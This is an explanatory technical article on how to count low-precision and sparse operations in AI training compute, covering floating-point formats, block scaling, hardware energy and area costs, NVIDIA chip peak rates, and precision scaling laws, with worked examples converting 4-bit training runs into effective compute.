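# Counting low-precision and sparse operations in AI compute

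## What is an operation, and what does precision mean?

AI compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train and run AI models. Researchers, companies and governments count it in operations, mostly multiplications and additions of the numbers inside a neural network. They use the totals to compare models, to estimate how much hardware a company or country has, and to decide which chips and models a law covers. A computer can store a number in 64 bits or in 4, and arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits runs faster but rounds more coarsely. Anyone who adds up operations therefore has to decide whether a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 64-bit one.

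The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA announced in 2022, has a highest theoretical rate of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format, and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers in the FP8 format. These figures come from *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, the slides of a talk by Wehrstedt, a researcher at Meta. NVIDIA's product page lists rates twice as high for both formats because those rates assume matrices with many zeros, according to a footnote in the datasheet. The product page also lists 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 34 trillion for 64-bit.

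An H100 running for one day at its dense peak (the rate with no skipped zeros) performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in BF16, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in FP8. Which count to use in a total depends first on what an operation is, and then on what the total is meant to measure.

### One multiplication and one addition

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a table of input numbers, A, by a table of weights, B (also called parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), to produce a table of outputs. Each output comes from multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. NVIDIA (2022) calls the circuits that do this tensor cores, and describes the operation as matrix multiply and accumulate. In symbols, it is D = A × B + C, where C is the running total and D is the new total.

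A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. UT Austin's course notes *Counting flops* use the same rule. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix produces mn entries, each of which needs k multiply-accumulates, so the whole product takes 2mnk operations. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, that is about 137 billion operations. At its peak dense throughput, an H100 would take 0.14 milliseconds to do them in BF16 and 0.07 milliseconds in FP8.

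Chip makers follow the same convention. In a thread titled *A100* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent explains that the 312 trillion operations per second of the A100, the H100's predecessor, are 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions. Some research papers count the fused step once, though, and the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calls this the most common reason two papers disagree by a factor of two.

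Counts and rates are also easy to mix up. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second, but writers use "FLOPs" for either. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of EU guidance, defines training compute as a "cumulative number of floating point operations per second", which describes a rate instead of a total.

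### Range and precision

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, which is the digits after a leading 1:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − offset)

Exponent bits set the range, or how large or small a number the format can hold, and mantissa bits set the precision. With p mantissa bits, there are 2ᵖ equal steps between 1 and 2, another 2ᵖ between 2 and 4, and so on.

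| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8,388,608 |
| TF32 | 19 in use | 8 | 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
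| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 127 | 1 |

Unlike the other formats, INT8 holds only whole numbers, from −128 to 127. An INT8 operation is therefore not a floating-point operation, and NVIDIA lists its speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) instead of teraFLOPS.

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. FP16 has finer steps, but its range is so narrow that engineers have to rescale the training loss (the measure of a model's error) to keep values inside it, as NVIDIA notes in its software documentation. BF16 keeps the whole range of FP32 but gives up precision. Wehrstedt concludes from the history of the two formats that training copes well with imprecise numbers but badly with numbers that overflow or get rounded to zero.

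Eight bits can't hold both a wide exponent and a usable mantissa, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two encodings, each named for its number of exponent and mantissa bits. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the values passed between layers), and E5M2 for gradients (the corrections computed in training), which were expected to need the wider range. It also reuses E4M3's codes for infinity to represent ordinary numbers, which raises the format's maximum from 240 to 448. Practice has since moved away from the split between formats. Wehrstedt reports that E5M2 gradients worked poorly and that using E4M3 throughout works better.

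Rounding the number 0.3 makes the differences concrete. In binary notation it is 1.2 × 2⁻².

- BF16 has 128 steps between 0.25 and 0.5, and the nearest value is 0.30078, an error of about 0.3%.
- E4M3 has 8 steps there. The nearest value is 0.3125, about 4% too high.
- FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The nearest is 0.5, which is off by two thirds.

Some training methods round at random to reduce the effect of rounding error. In FP4, a program can round 0.3 to 0.5 six times out of ten and to 0 otherwise, so the average over many roundings is still 0.3.

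### Block scaling

FP4 would be close to useless for training if it had to hold raw values. Engineers therefore multiply the numbers by a scale factor that moves them into the range the format can represent, then divide it out after the matrix multiplication. One factor for a whole matrix is often enough at 8 bits. For shorter formats, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested an open standard called MX in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*. In MX, every block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two, so the 4-bit version, MXFP4, takes 4.25 bits of storage per number.

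NVIDIA's own variant, NVFP4, halves the block to 16 numbers and stores the scale in E4M3, which can hold values between the powers of two (NVIDIA, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). A second scale, in FP32, covers the whole matrix. Excluding the FP32 scale, storage is 4.5 bits per number.

In a block whose largest value is 1.2, the conversion procedure of Rouhani and colleagues gives a scale of 1/4, so a value of 0.3 is scaled to 1.2, rounds to 1 in FP4, and comes back as 0.25. NVFP4 can set its scale near 0.2, which puts the largest value close to the format's maximum of 6. The 0.3 is then scaled to roughly 1.5, which FP4 can represent, and comes back as about 0.305. Without scaling, FP4 would round 0.3 to 0.5, an error of two thirds, so NVFP4's scaling cuts the error in this block to less than 2%. If the largest value were 24 instead of 1.2, both formats would turn 0.3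 into zero. Smaller blocks help because a single large value then affects fewer neighbours.

The multiplier still receives 4-bit numbers. The bit length of an operation is the length of those inputs, excluding their share of the bits that store the scale.

### The accumulator

The name of a format describes the inputs to the multiplication, but the running total needs more bits. If you add 0.3 a thousand times and keep the total in E4M3, it stops at 8 instead of reaching 300. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 can represent only whole numbers, so 8.3 rounds back to 8. Tensor cores avoid this by keeping the total in a wider register, called the accumulator.

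The width of the accumulator, the register that sums the products, affects the accuracy of the result. NVIDIA announced the H100 with 32-bit and 16-bit accumulators for FP8. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a variant of the H100, it found that FP8 multiplications kept only around 14 bits of precision in the sum. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a largest relative error of nearly 2% in a test with 4,096 products per output. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the partial sums into true FP32 registers after every 128 products. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later described the hardware accumulator as a 22-bit register with 13 mantissa bits. For NVFP4 on its newer Blackwell chips, NVIDIA lists the final sum as FP32. An "FP8 operation" or "FP4 operation" therefore multiplies low-precision numbers and adds the products at much higher precision.

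### What stays at 16 or 32 bits

A training run "in FP8" uses FP8 for only some of its operations. In mixed-precision training, most matrix multiplications take inputs with fewer bits, while other steps keep a longer format. A linear layer, which multiplies activations by weights, needs three matrix multiplications per training step: a forward one to compute the output, and two backward ones to compute the gradients of the activations and of the weights. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. It kept BF16 or FP32 for attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another), normalisation, the input and output layers, and the gate that routes words to different parts of the network.

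The weights are stored twice. The multiplications use a lower-precision copy, and the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, keeps a master copy in FP32. Without the master copy, small updates would be lost to rounding, because 1 plus 0.001 rounds to 1 in BF16. DeepSeek also accumulated gradients in FP32 but found that BF16 was precise enough for the optimiser's running averages.

At 4 bits, more of the network usually has to stay in higher precision. NVIDIA found that training diverged when every linear layer used FP4. In a 12-billion-parameter model, it kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them near the end, a choice it called conservative. In a later comparison on 8-billion-parameter models, it needed BF16 only in the last four transformer layers. For the far larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept the final 15% of the network, the attention projections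 and several other components in higher precision. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained in NVFP4 on about 4.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) without keeping its first or last layers in higher precision. Because the recipe varies, readers can't tell from the label "FP4 training" what share of a run's operations had 4-bit inputs.

### Training compute and utilisation

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is a count, with no time in it.

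The usual approximation for language models is 6 × parameters × tokens. The factor is 6 because, for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate in each of the three matrix multiplications above, and each multiply-accumulate is two operations. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but activates only 55 billion for any one token, and NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out the multiplications inside attention that involve no weights, and it has no term for precision.

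Utilisation is the rate at which hardware performs the operations a run needs, divided by a stated peak rate of that hardware. It is below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 that performs 400 trillion of these operations per second has a utilisation of 40% against its BF16 peak and 20% against its FP8 peak, so the percentage means little unless the peak is given with it.

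### Three ways to count

Equal counting treats every operation as one, whatever its number format. By this method, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H100 does twice as many operations in a day of running in FP8 as in a day of running in BF16.

Bit-weighted counting multiplies each operation by its bit length and divides by 16, so an 8-bit operation counts as a half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. On this measure, the H100's two days both total 8.5 × 10¹⁹. The total for Nemotron 3 Ultra depends on the mix of formats. If 80% of its operations had 4-bit inputs and the rest 16-bit (an invented split, for illustration), the weighted total would be 2.6 × 10²⁴.

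Effective compute is instead the amount of 16-bit training compute that would have reached the same loss. Measuring it requires training models in both formats and comparing them. NVIDIA did a partial version of this for Nemotron 3 Ultra. At three points in the run, it copied the model, continued training the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap in training loss of under 0.4%. That suggests an effective compute somewhat below 6.6 × 10²⁴. How far below is harder to say, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows at this scale, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a much larger gap in compute.

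## How much hardware does a low-precision operation need?

When operations use fewer bits, the parts of a chip shrink at different rates. A multiplier shrinks roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, while the memory and wires that supply it shrink only in proportion to that length. Some of the remaining circuitry hardly shrinks at all. An 8-bit operation therefore does not necessarily need half the chip area or half the energy of a 16-bit one, which would be one argument for counting operations in proportion to their bits.

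### The multiplier

A binary multiplier does long multiplication. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results in shifted rows. Each one-digit product needs only an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Two n-bit numbers produce n² of these products, and *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) estimates that summing them takes roughly n² adders. Doubling the length of both numbers therefore roughly quadruples the multiplier's size and power use.

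For a floating-point number, n is the length of the significand, which is the mantissa plus a leading 1 that isn't stored. The hardware only has to add the exponents. For example, to multiply 1.5 by 3 in FP4, it multiplies 1.1 × 2⁰ by 1.1 × 2¹, where 1.1 is in binary. The two significands give four one-bit products, which add up to 10.01 in binary, or 2.25. The exponents add up to 1, so the result is 2.25 × 2, or 4.5.

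| Format | Bits multiplied | One-bit products | Compared with BF16 | Bits in the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 9 | 64 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1.9 | 32 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 32 |
| INT8 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 | 0.14 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 8 |

Each step from BF16 to E4M3 to FP4 halves the number of bits going into the multiplier and cuts the number of one-bit products to a quarter. The size of real multipliers roughly follows this rule. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, report that the BF16 multipliers in Google's TPU chips take about half the silicon of a typical FP16 multiplier and an eighth of an FP32 one. INT8 has half as many bits as BF16, but all eight of them go into the multiplication, so it needs a multiplier of about the same size.

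### Adding up the products

The hardware needed to add the products to the running total doesn't follow the square rule. In *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), Zhao, Ao and colleagues generated a separate multiply-accumulate circuit for each combination of formats and estimated its area and power on a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. In the five formats for which they broke down the circuit's area, the accumulator was always the largest part, at 39–66% of the total.

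The accumulator is large because products of floating-point numbers vary widely in size, and the hardware has to line them up before adding them. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is 2⁻⁹ and the largest is 448, so positive products range from 2⁻¹⁸ to about 200,000. Zhao and colleagues' circuits add four products at a time. By their formula, the sum needs a field 39 bits wide in E4M3 but only 11 bits in FP4. An extra exponent bit adds little hardware to the multiplier but a lot to the adder, because it widens the range of the products, so E5M2 needs 67 bits even though its multiplier is smaller than E4M3's. Between the 11-bit and 67-bit cases, the area of the whole circuit grew 4.9 times and its power 2.6 times.

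On a finished chip, measured energy use falls proportionally less than the number of one-bit products does. Going from FP16 to BF16 cuts those products by nearly half, but in *FPnew* (2020), an open-source floating-point unit, it reduced the energy of a combined multiply-and-add by only 12%. Going from 16 bits to 8 reduced the energy by about half.

Comparisons between FP8 and INT8 also depend on the adder, and their results disagree. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that FP8 needs 53% more gates than INT8 with a 16-bit result, and 183% more with a 32-bit one. *Integer or Floating Point?* (2023) finds almost identical areas for the two on a 7-nanometre process with a 16-bit accumulator, because the smaller floating-point multiplier makes up for the larger adder. In a hardware model by Chen, Wu and colleagues (*INT v.s. FP*, 2025), INT8 uses 37% less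 energy and 21% less area than FP8 when both use block scaling. Two operations with the same number of bits can evidently differ in gates or energy by a third or more, depending on the design around the multiplier.

Block scaling requires extra hardware. Applying MX's power-of-two scales only shifts the digits of a sum, but applying NVFP4's fractional scales requires multiplication. Zhao and colleagues found that in 4-bit designs, a fractional scale could add about 5% to the area of the whole system and 21% to its power. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) proposes a 4-bit format with one main scale for every 64 numbers and estimates that adding it to an existing chip would add about a third as much area as adding NVFP4.

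### The energy cost of moving numbers

Chip designers often cite a table of energy use per operation that Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, presented in a 2014 keynote. The table is for a 45-nanometre process and gives energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by one of the TPU's designers, lists 0.03 pJ for an 8-bit addition. Google's slides for Hot Chips (2019), a chip-design conference, list 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for one access to DRAM, the memory outside the processor, which is more than 40,000 times the energy of that addition.

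Arithmetic has become cheaper since then, but wires have improved less. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a reader's notes on a paper from the TPU team, gives the gains in energy efficiency between 45 and 7 nanometres:

- 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers
- 2.4 to 4.3 times for adders
- 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory
- less than 2 times for wires.

DRAM improved by 6.3 times, thanks to a new way of stacking memory next to the processor.

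For more recent chips, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts an FP16 operation at about 0.15 pJ, moving one bit across a chip at 0.6 pJ, and reading one bit from DRAM at about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes 80 pJ, as much energy as about 530 operations. An 8-bit number takes 40 pJ, and an NVFP4 number takes about 22 pJ, including its share of the block scale. The energy needed to move a number is thus close to proportional to its number of bits.

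The energy used to fetch a number from DRAM matters less the more often the chip reuses that number. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows uses each input in 4,096 multiply-accumulates. If the chip fetched each input from DRAM only once, the 80 pJ would come to about 0.01 pJ per operation. Moving data within the chip also takes energy. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, estimates that moving a bit just 10 micrometres along a wire takes as much energy as adding it. Dally, who is NVIDIA's chief scientist, favors numbers with fewer bits because the energy for moving them falls in proportion to the bit count and the energy for math falls with its square.

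Handling instructions used to take far more energy than the arithmetic itself. On Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times the energy of a single FP16 multiply-and-add, so a shorter number format would have saved almost nothing. A tensor-core instruction does a whole block of a matrix multiplication, which reduces the overhead to 22% for FP16. Because there is little other energy use left to cut, the number format has a large effect on how much energy an AI chip uses.

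### Four bits against eight

An FP4 operation would take a quarter of the energy of an FP8 operation if all the energy went to the multiplier, and half if it all went to moving data. Four sets of results compare complete designs.

Dally's slides include measurements of a 5-nanometre test chip that NVIDIA built. At its most efficient voltage, the chip performed 39.1 trillion INT8 operations per second per watt, or 91.1 trillion with INT4. That is 0.026 and 0.011 pJ per operation, but half of the test inputs were zeros, which reduced the energy used. *VMXDOTP* (2026), an extension for processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, reaches 753 billion operations per second per watt in MXFP8 and 1,570 billion in MXFP4. Chen and colleagues modelled a matrix unit at equal throughput in each format. Zhao and colleagues also held throughput constant, but they included memory, data movement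 and the circuits that convert results back to a short format.

| Design | Formats | Energy, 4-bit ÷ 8-bit | Area, 4-bit ÷ 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally, test chip | INT4, INT8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| *VMXDOTP* | MXFP4, MXFP8 | 0.48 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues, model | NVFP4, MXFP8 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Zhao and colleagues, synthesis | FP4, FP8 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The energy ratios are all close to a half and well above a quarter. The area ratios vary more. In Zhao and colleagues' design, most of the silicon supports the multipliers and is needed whatever the format, so halving the bits reduced the area by only 14%. The test chip's 0.50 isn't independent evidence about area, because the same silicon does twice as many operations per second in INT4.

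### Why halving the bits usually doubles the speed

Most AI chips support several number formats, and building a separate circuit for each would waste space. *MFSA* (2026) describes a common alternative in which the formats share one wide unit. The input wires of a unit built for one 32-bit number can carry two 16-bit numbers or four 8-bit ones. The hardware splits its big multiplier into smaller ones, multiplies all the pairs at once and adds the products.

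Splitting a multiplier in this way could yield more speed than chips usually gain. One 16-bit integer multiplier contains enough circuitry for about four 8-bit ones, but wires that carry one pair of 16-bit numbers can carry only two pairs of 8-bit numbers, so the rate only doubles and some of the multiplier sits idle. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that a chip's 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, to match the bandwidth that feeds it.

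Multiplier size can also limit throughput. In *MFSA*, INT8 runs at only the FP16 rate, two products at a time, because an 8-bit integer doesn't fit the small multipliers used for FP8. INT4 fits them, so it runs at the FP8 rate.

### Peak rates by format

The table gives the peak dense throughput of five generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, in trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA lists the B200 and B300 in servers of eight chips, often at the sparse rate, so the table shows an eighth of each listed figure, or a sixteenth where the rate is sparse. The figures for Rubin, the newest chip, are preliminary.

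| Chip | FP16/BF16 | INT8 | FP8 | FP6 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | none | none | 1,248 (INT4) |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | none | none |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 (FP4) |
| B300 | 2,250 | about 190 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 13,500 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 250 | 17,500 | 17,500 | 35,000 (FP4) |

Up to the B200, halving the bits doubled the rate every time. The exception is FP6, which takes less memory than FP8 but runs no faster on any of these chips. One of the two standard 6-bit formats has the same 4-bit significand as the FP8 format E4M3, so it needs the same multiplier.

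The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, breaks the pattern at 4 bits, where its rate is three times its 8-bit rate. It has 208 billion transistors, the same as the B200, and NVIDIA makes both on the same process. NVIDIA raised the FP4 rate by half, left the FP8 and BF16 rates unchanged, and cut the INT8 rate by more than 95%. It also cut the rate for FP64, which scientific simulations often need, from 37 trillion operations per second to about 1.25 trillion. The space for the extra 4-bit hardware probably came partly from the units that AI customers use least. The chip's maximum power also rose, from 1,200 to 1,400 watts.

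In Rubin, the jump in speed comes between 16 and 8 bits instead. Its FP8 rate is 4.4 times its BF16 rate, and its FP4 rate is twice its FP8 rate. INT8 is still supported but runs 16 times slower than BF16. The FP64 rate is back up to 33 trillion operations per second, and NVIDIA also advertises 200 trillion for FP64 matrix multiplication through emulation. The emulation software builds each FP64 multiplication out of many lower-precision ones on the tensor cores. Google's TPU v2 and v3 handled FP32 in a similar way, with several passes through a BF16 unit.

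NVIDIA did not have to drop INT8 for arithmetic reasons. Chen and colleagues argue that the industry is wrong to favor FP8 over INT8, since INT8 with block scaling was both more hardware-efficient and more accurate in their tests. However, running INT8 at the FP8 rate takes twice as many 8-bit multipliers as BF16 needs, while FP8 can use much smaller multipliers.

*Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) measured INT8 at 1.79 to 1.98 times the FP16 rate on Apple's M5, a chip for personal computers. Reducing one of the two inputs to 4 bits brought no further gain. With a 16-bit activation and a 4-bit weight, the M5 was slower than in plain FP16 because it first has to convert the weight.

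### What weight would the hardware justify?

There are at least three ways to turn these hardware requirements into a weight: counting bits, counting one-bit products in the multiplier, and measuring chip time by dividing a chip's BF16 peak by its peak in the shorter format.

| Basis for the weight | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One-bit products (E4M3 for FP8) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
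| Chip time, H100 | 1 | 0.50 | none |
| Chip time, B200 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chip time, B300 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Chip time, Rubin | 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Weighting operations by the square of the significand width has the least support. It describes one component accurately, but it is far from matching the energy use of any complete design above. Weighting by the number of bits fits the energy results fairly well and exactly matches the peak rates of the A100, H100 and B200.

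It fits the newest chips badly. In an hour at its dense FP4 peak, a Rubin chip performs 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations, which bit-weighted counting turns into 3.2 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations. In BF16 the same chip could do only 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in that hour. Bit-weighting therefore credits it with more than twice the 16-bit work it could have done. (These are peak rates; in NVIDIA's training tests on B200s, NVFP4 was only 1.59 times as fast as BF16.)

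Chip-time weights would fix that, but they would make the total depend on the machine. A training run of 10²⁵ FP8 operations would count as 5 × 10²⁴ on H100s and 2.3 × 10²⁴ on Rubin chips, even if the two runs produced identical models. An INT8 operation would count as half a BF16 operation on an H100 and as 16 BF16 operations on Rubin. These weights suit questions about one kind of chip, such as how much 16-bit work a data centre could do if it stopped running FP4. For a total that spans several kinds of chip, the number of bits is a better proxy for how much hardware an operation needs, though it increasingly overstates the hardware needed for 4-bit and 8-bit operations on chips designed around them.

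## How much does a model learn from a low-precision operation?

Many chips can do about twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones in the same time or with the same energy. Using 4-bit operations is worthwhile only if the extra operations make up for the damage from rounding. Rounding adds errors to every multiplication, so a model trained in a low-precision format usually ends with a higher loss than a 16-bit model with the same number of parameters and tokens.

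Researchers measure the difference by training many small models at different precisions and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their final losses. The formula gives a low-precision run's effective compute, and dividing that by the number of operations in the run gives an efficiency factor. If the factor for 8-bit training is 0.8, each 8-bit operation is worth 0.8 of a 16-bit one. For 4-bit training, published results imply factors from below 0.001 to about 0.6, and most of that spread comes from differences in training method.

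### Lost precision as lost parameters

The usual scaling law for 16-bit training, the Chinchilla law, is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. In these runs they varied the precision of the weights, the activations, and the keys and values that attention stores, from 3 bits up to 16. They could describe the damage by replacing N with a smaller, "effective" number of parameters:

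N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

Each P is the bit length of one part, and each γ is a fitted constant for that part's sensitivity. With many bits, every bracket is close to 1 and the model keeps nearly all its parameters. The brackets multiply because the effects of rounding the three parts were nearly independent. Activations were more sensitive than weights. Runs with 3-bit activations often diverged, while runs with 3-bit weights stayed stable.

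Kumar and colleagues calculated the compute for a training run as C = (6/16) × N × D × P, which is the usual formula with bit-weighted counting.

The two formulas together determine the best precision. If rounding to P bits leaves a fraction f(P) of the parameters effective, then on a fixed budget, effective parameters times tokens is proportional to f(P) ÷ P. The best P maximizes this ratio, whatever the size of the budget. The table is for the case where all three parts have the same precision. It uses the paper's fitted constants, including small offsets omitted from the formula above.

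| Bits | Share of parameters left | Cost of an operation | Share ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for training is 7 to 8 bits. They concluded that 16-bit training wastes bits, and that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision. As a check, they trained models of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, using equal compute for each, and the best precision was again close to 7 or 8 bits.

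These factors come from a narrow set of experiments. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to integer formats, simulated the rounding in software, and rounded only the forward pass, which is about a third of the operations in training. They also warn that the constants depend heavily on the model design and the data, and they present the shape of the formula, rather than the numbers, as their result.

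### The optimum moves towards 4 bits

Counting bits works reasonably well for integers, where each extra bit halves the distance between neighbouring values. In a floating-point format, exponent bits and mantissa bits do different jobs. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by a group led from Tencent, treats them separately. It draws on 366 runs, most of them with 41 million to 679 million parameters and 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Instead of shrinking N, its law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

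extra loss = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) / (γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν)

Smaller blocks reduce the extra loss, and an exponent bit helps slightly more than a mantissa bit. The best trade-off between compute and quality was between 4 and 8 bits. This law has no single efficiency factor, because the extra loss grows with the amount of data. It may also underestimate the extra loss from short formats, because the experiments rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, and used the inputs that tolerated rounding best. Low-precision hardware normally needs both inputs in a short format.

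Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, kept the idea of effective parameters but replaced the number of bits with a measured error. They round random numbers from a bell curve to a given format and take the average squared error. They then use a fitted function to convert that error into a "capacity", the share of parameters that remains effective. For integer formats, their prediction error was 0.0021, against 0.0045 for the formula from Kumar and colleagues.

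This approach lets a chip designer compare formats without training anything. It suggests, for example, that FP4 has no advantage over INT4. Capacities multiply when changes are combined, so if a model has 4-bit weights and half of them are set to zero, its capacity is the product of the capacities for each change alone. The evidence comes from models of 30 million to 200 million parameters trained on 100 tokens per parameter, again with rounding in the forward pass only.

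Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, included the backward pass. Their training method, also called Quartet, uses MXFP4 for all three matrix multiplications in every linear layer. They fitted this law:

loss = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

The factor eff_N accounts for rounding in the forward pass, which makes the model behave like a smaller one. The factor eff_D accounts for rounding in the backward pass, which distorts the gradients, so the model needs more tokens to learn the same amount.

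The forward pass needs the smallest possible rounding error. In the backward pass, it matters more that errors average out to zero, because a consistent bias in the gradients builds up over thousands of steps. Of the methods Castro and colleagues tested for the forward pass, QuEST had the highest eff_N, at 0.65, compared with 0.44 for random rounding. In the backward pass, however, QuEST had an eff_D of only 0.18, compared with 0.85 for random rounding. Quartet therefore uses QuEST in the forward pass and random rounding in the backward pass.

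They compared the result with older 4-bit methods on 30-million-parameter models, using 25 to 400 tokens per parameter. Multiplying the two factors gives the worth of one operation.

| Method | eff_N | eff_D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet (MXFP4) | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| LUQ (INT4) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| LUQ (FP4) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Jetfire (FP4) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

Jetfire was designed for 8-bit training, so its result here is little evidence of how well it works at 8 bits. But the table does show that how much a model learns from a 4-bit operation depends on the training method. The same hardware could do the arithmetic for Quartet and for a method with which the model learns almost nothing.

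Quartet also suggests that the best precision is lower than the earlier table indicates. With a factor of 0.60 instead of 0.19, a 4-bit operation delivers 2.4 per unit of compute, compared with 1.7 for the table's 7-bit optimum. The comparison is loose because the setups differ, but *QuEST* (2025), the paper on the forward-pass method, also favors 4 bits. In its tests on models of up to 800 million parameters, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than higher precisions for a given amount of compute.

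### Converting a 4-bit run into effective compute

Suppose a company uses Quartet to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Equal counting gives 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²² operations. To convert this into effective compute:

1. Multiply the parameters by 0.64, which gives 6.4 billion.
2. Multiply the tokens by 0.94, which gives 940 billion.
3. Apply the usual formula: 6 × 6.4 billion × 940 billion is about 3.6 × 10²².

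Other published factors for 4-bit training would give very different totals.

| Method of counting | Total |
|---|---|
| Equal counting | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Effective compute, Quartet | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Bit-weighted counting | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Effective compute, formula of Kumar and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Effective compute, LUQ (INT4) | 4.5 × 10²¹ |

The constants from Castro and colleagues also give a loss of 2.14 for the 4-bit run and 2.10 for the same run in full precision. This 1.7% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute.

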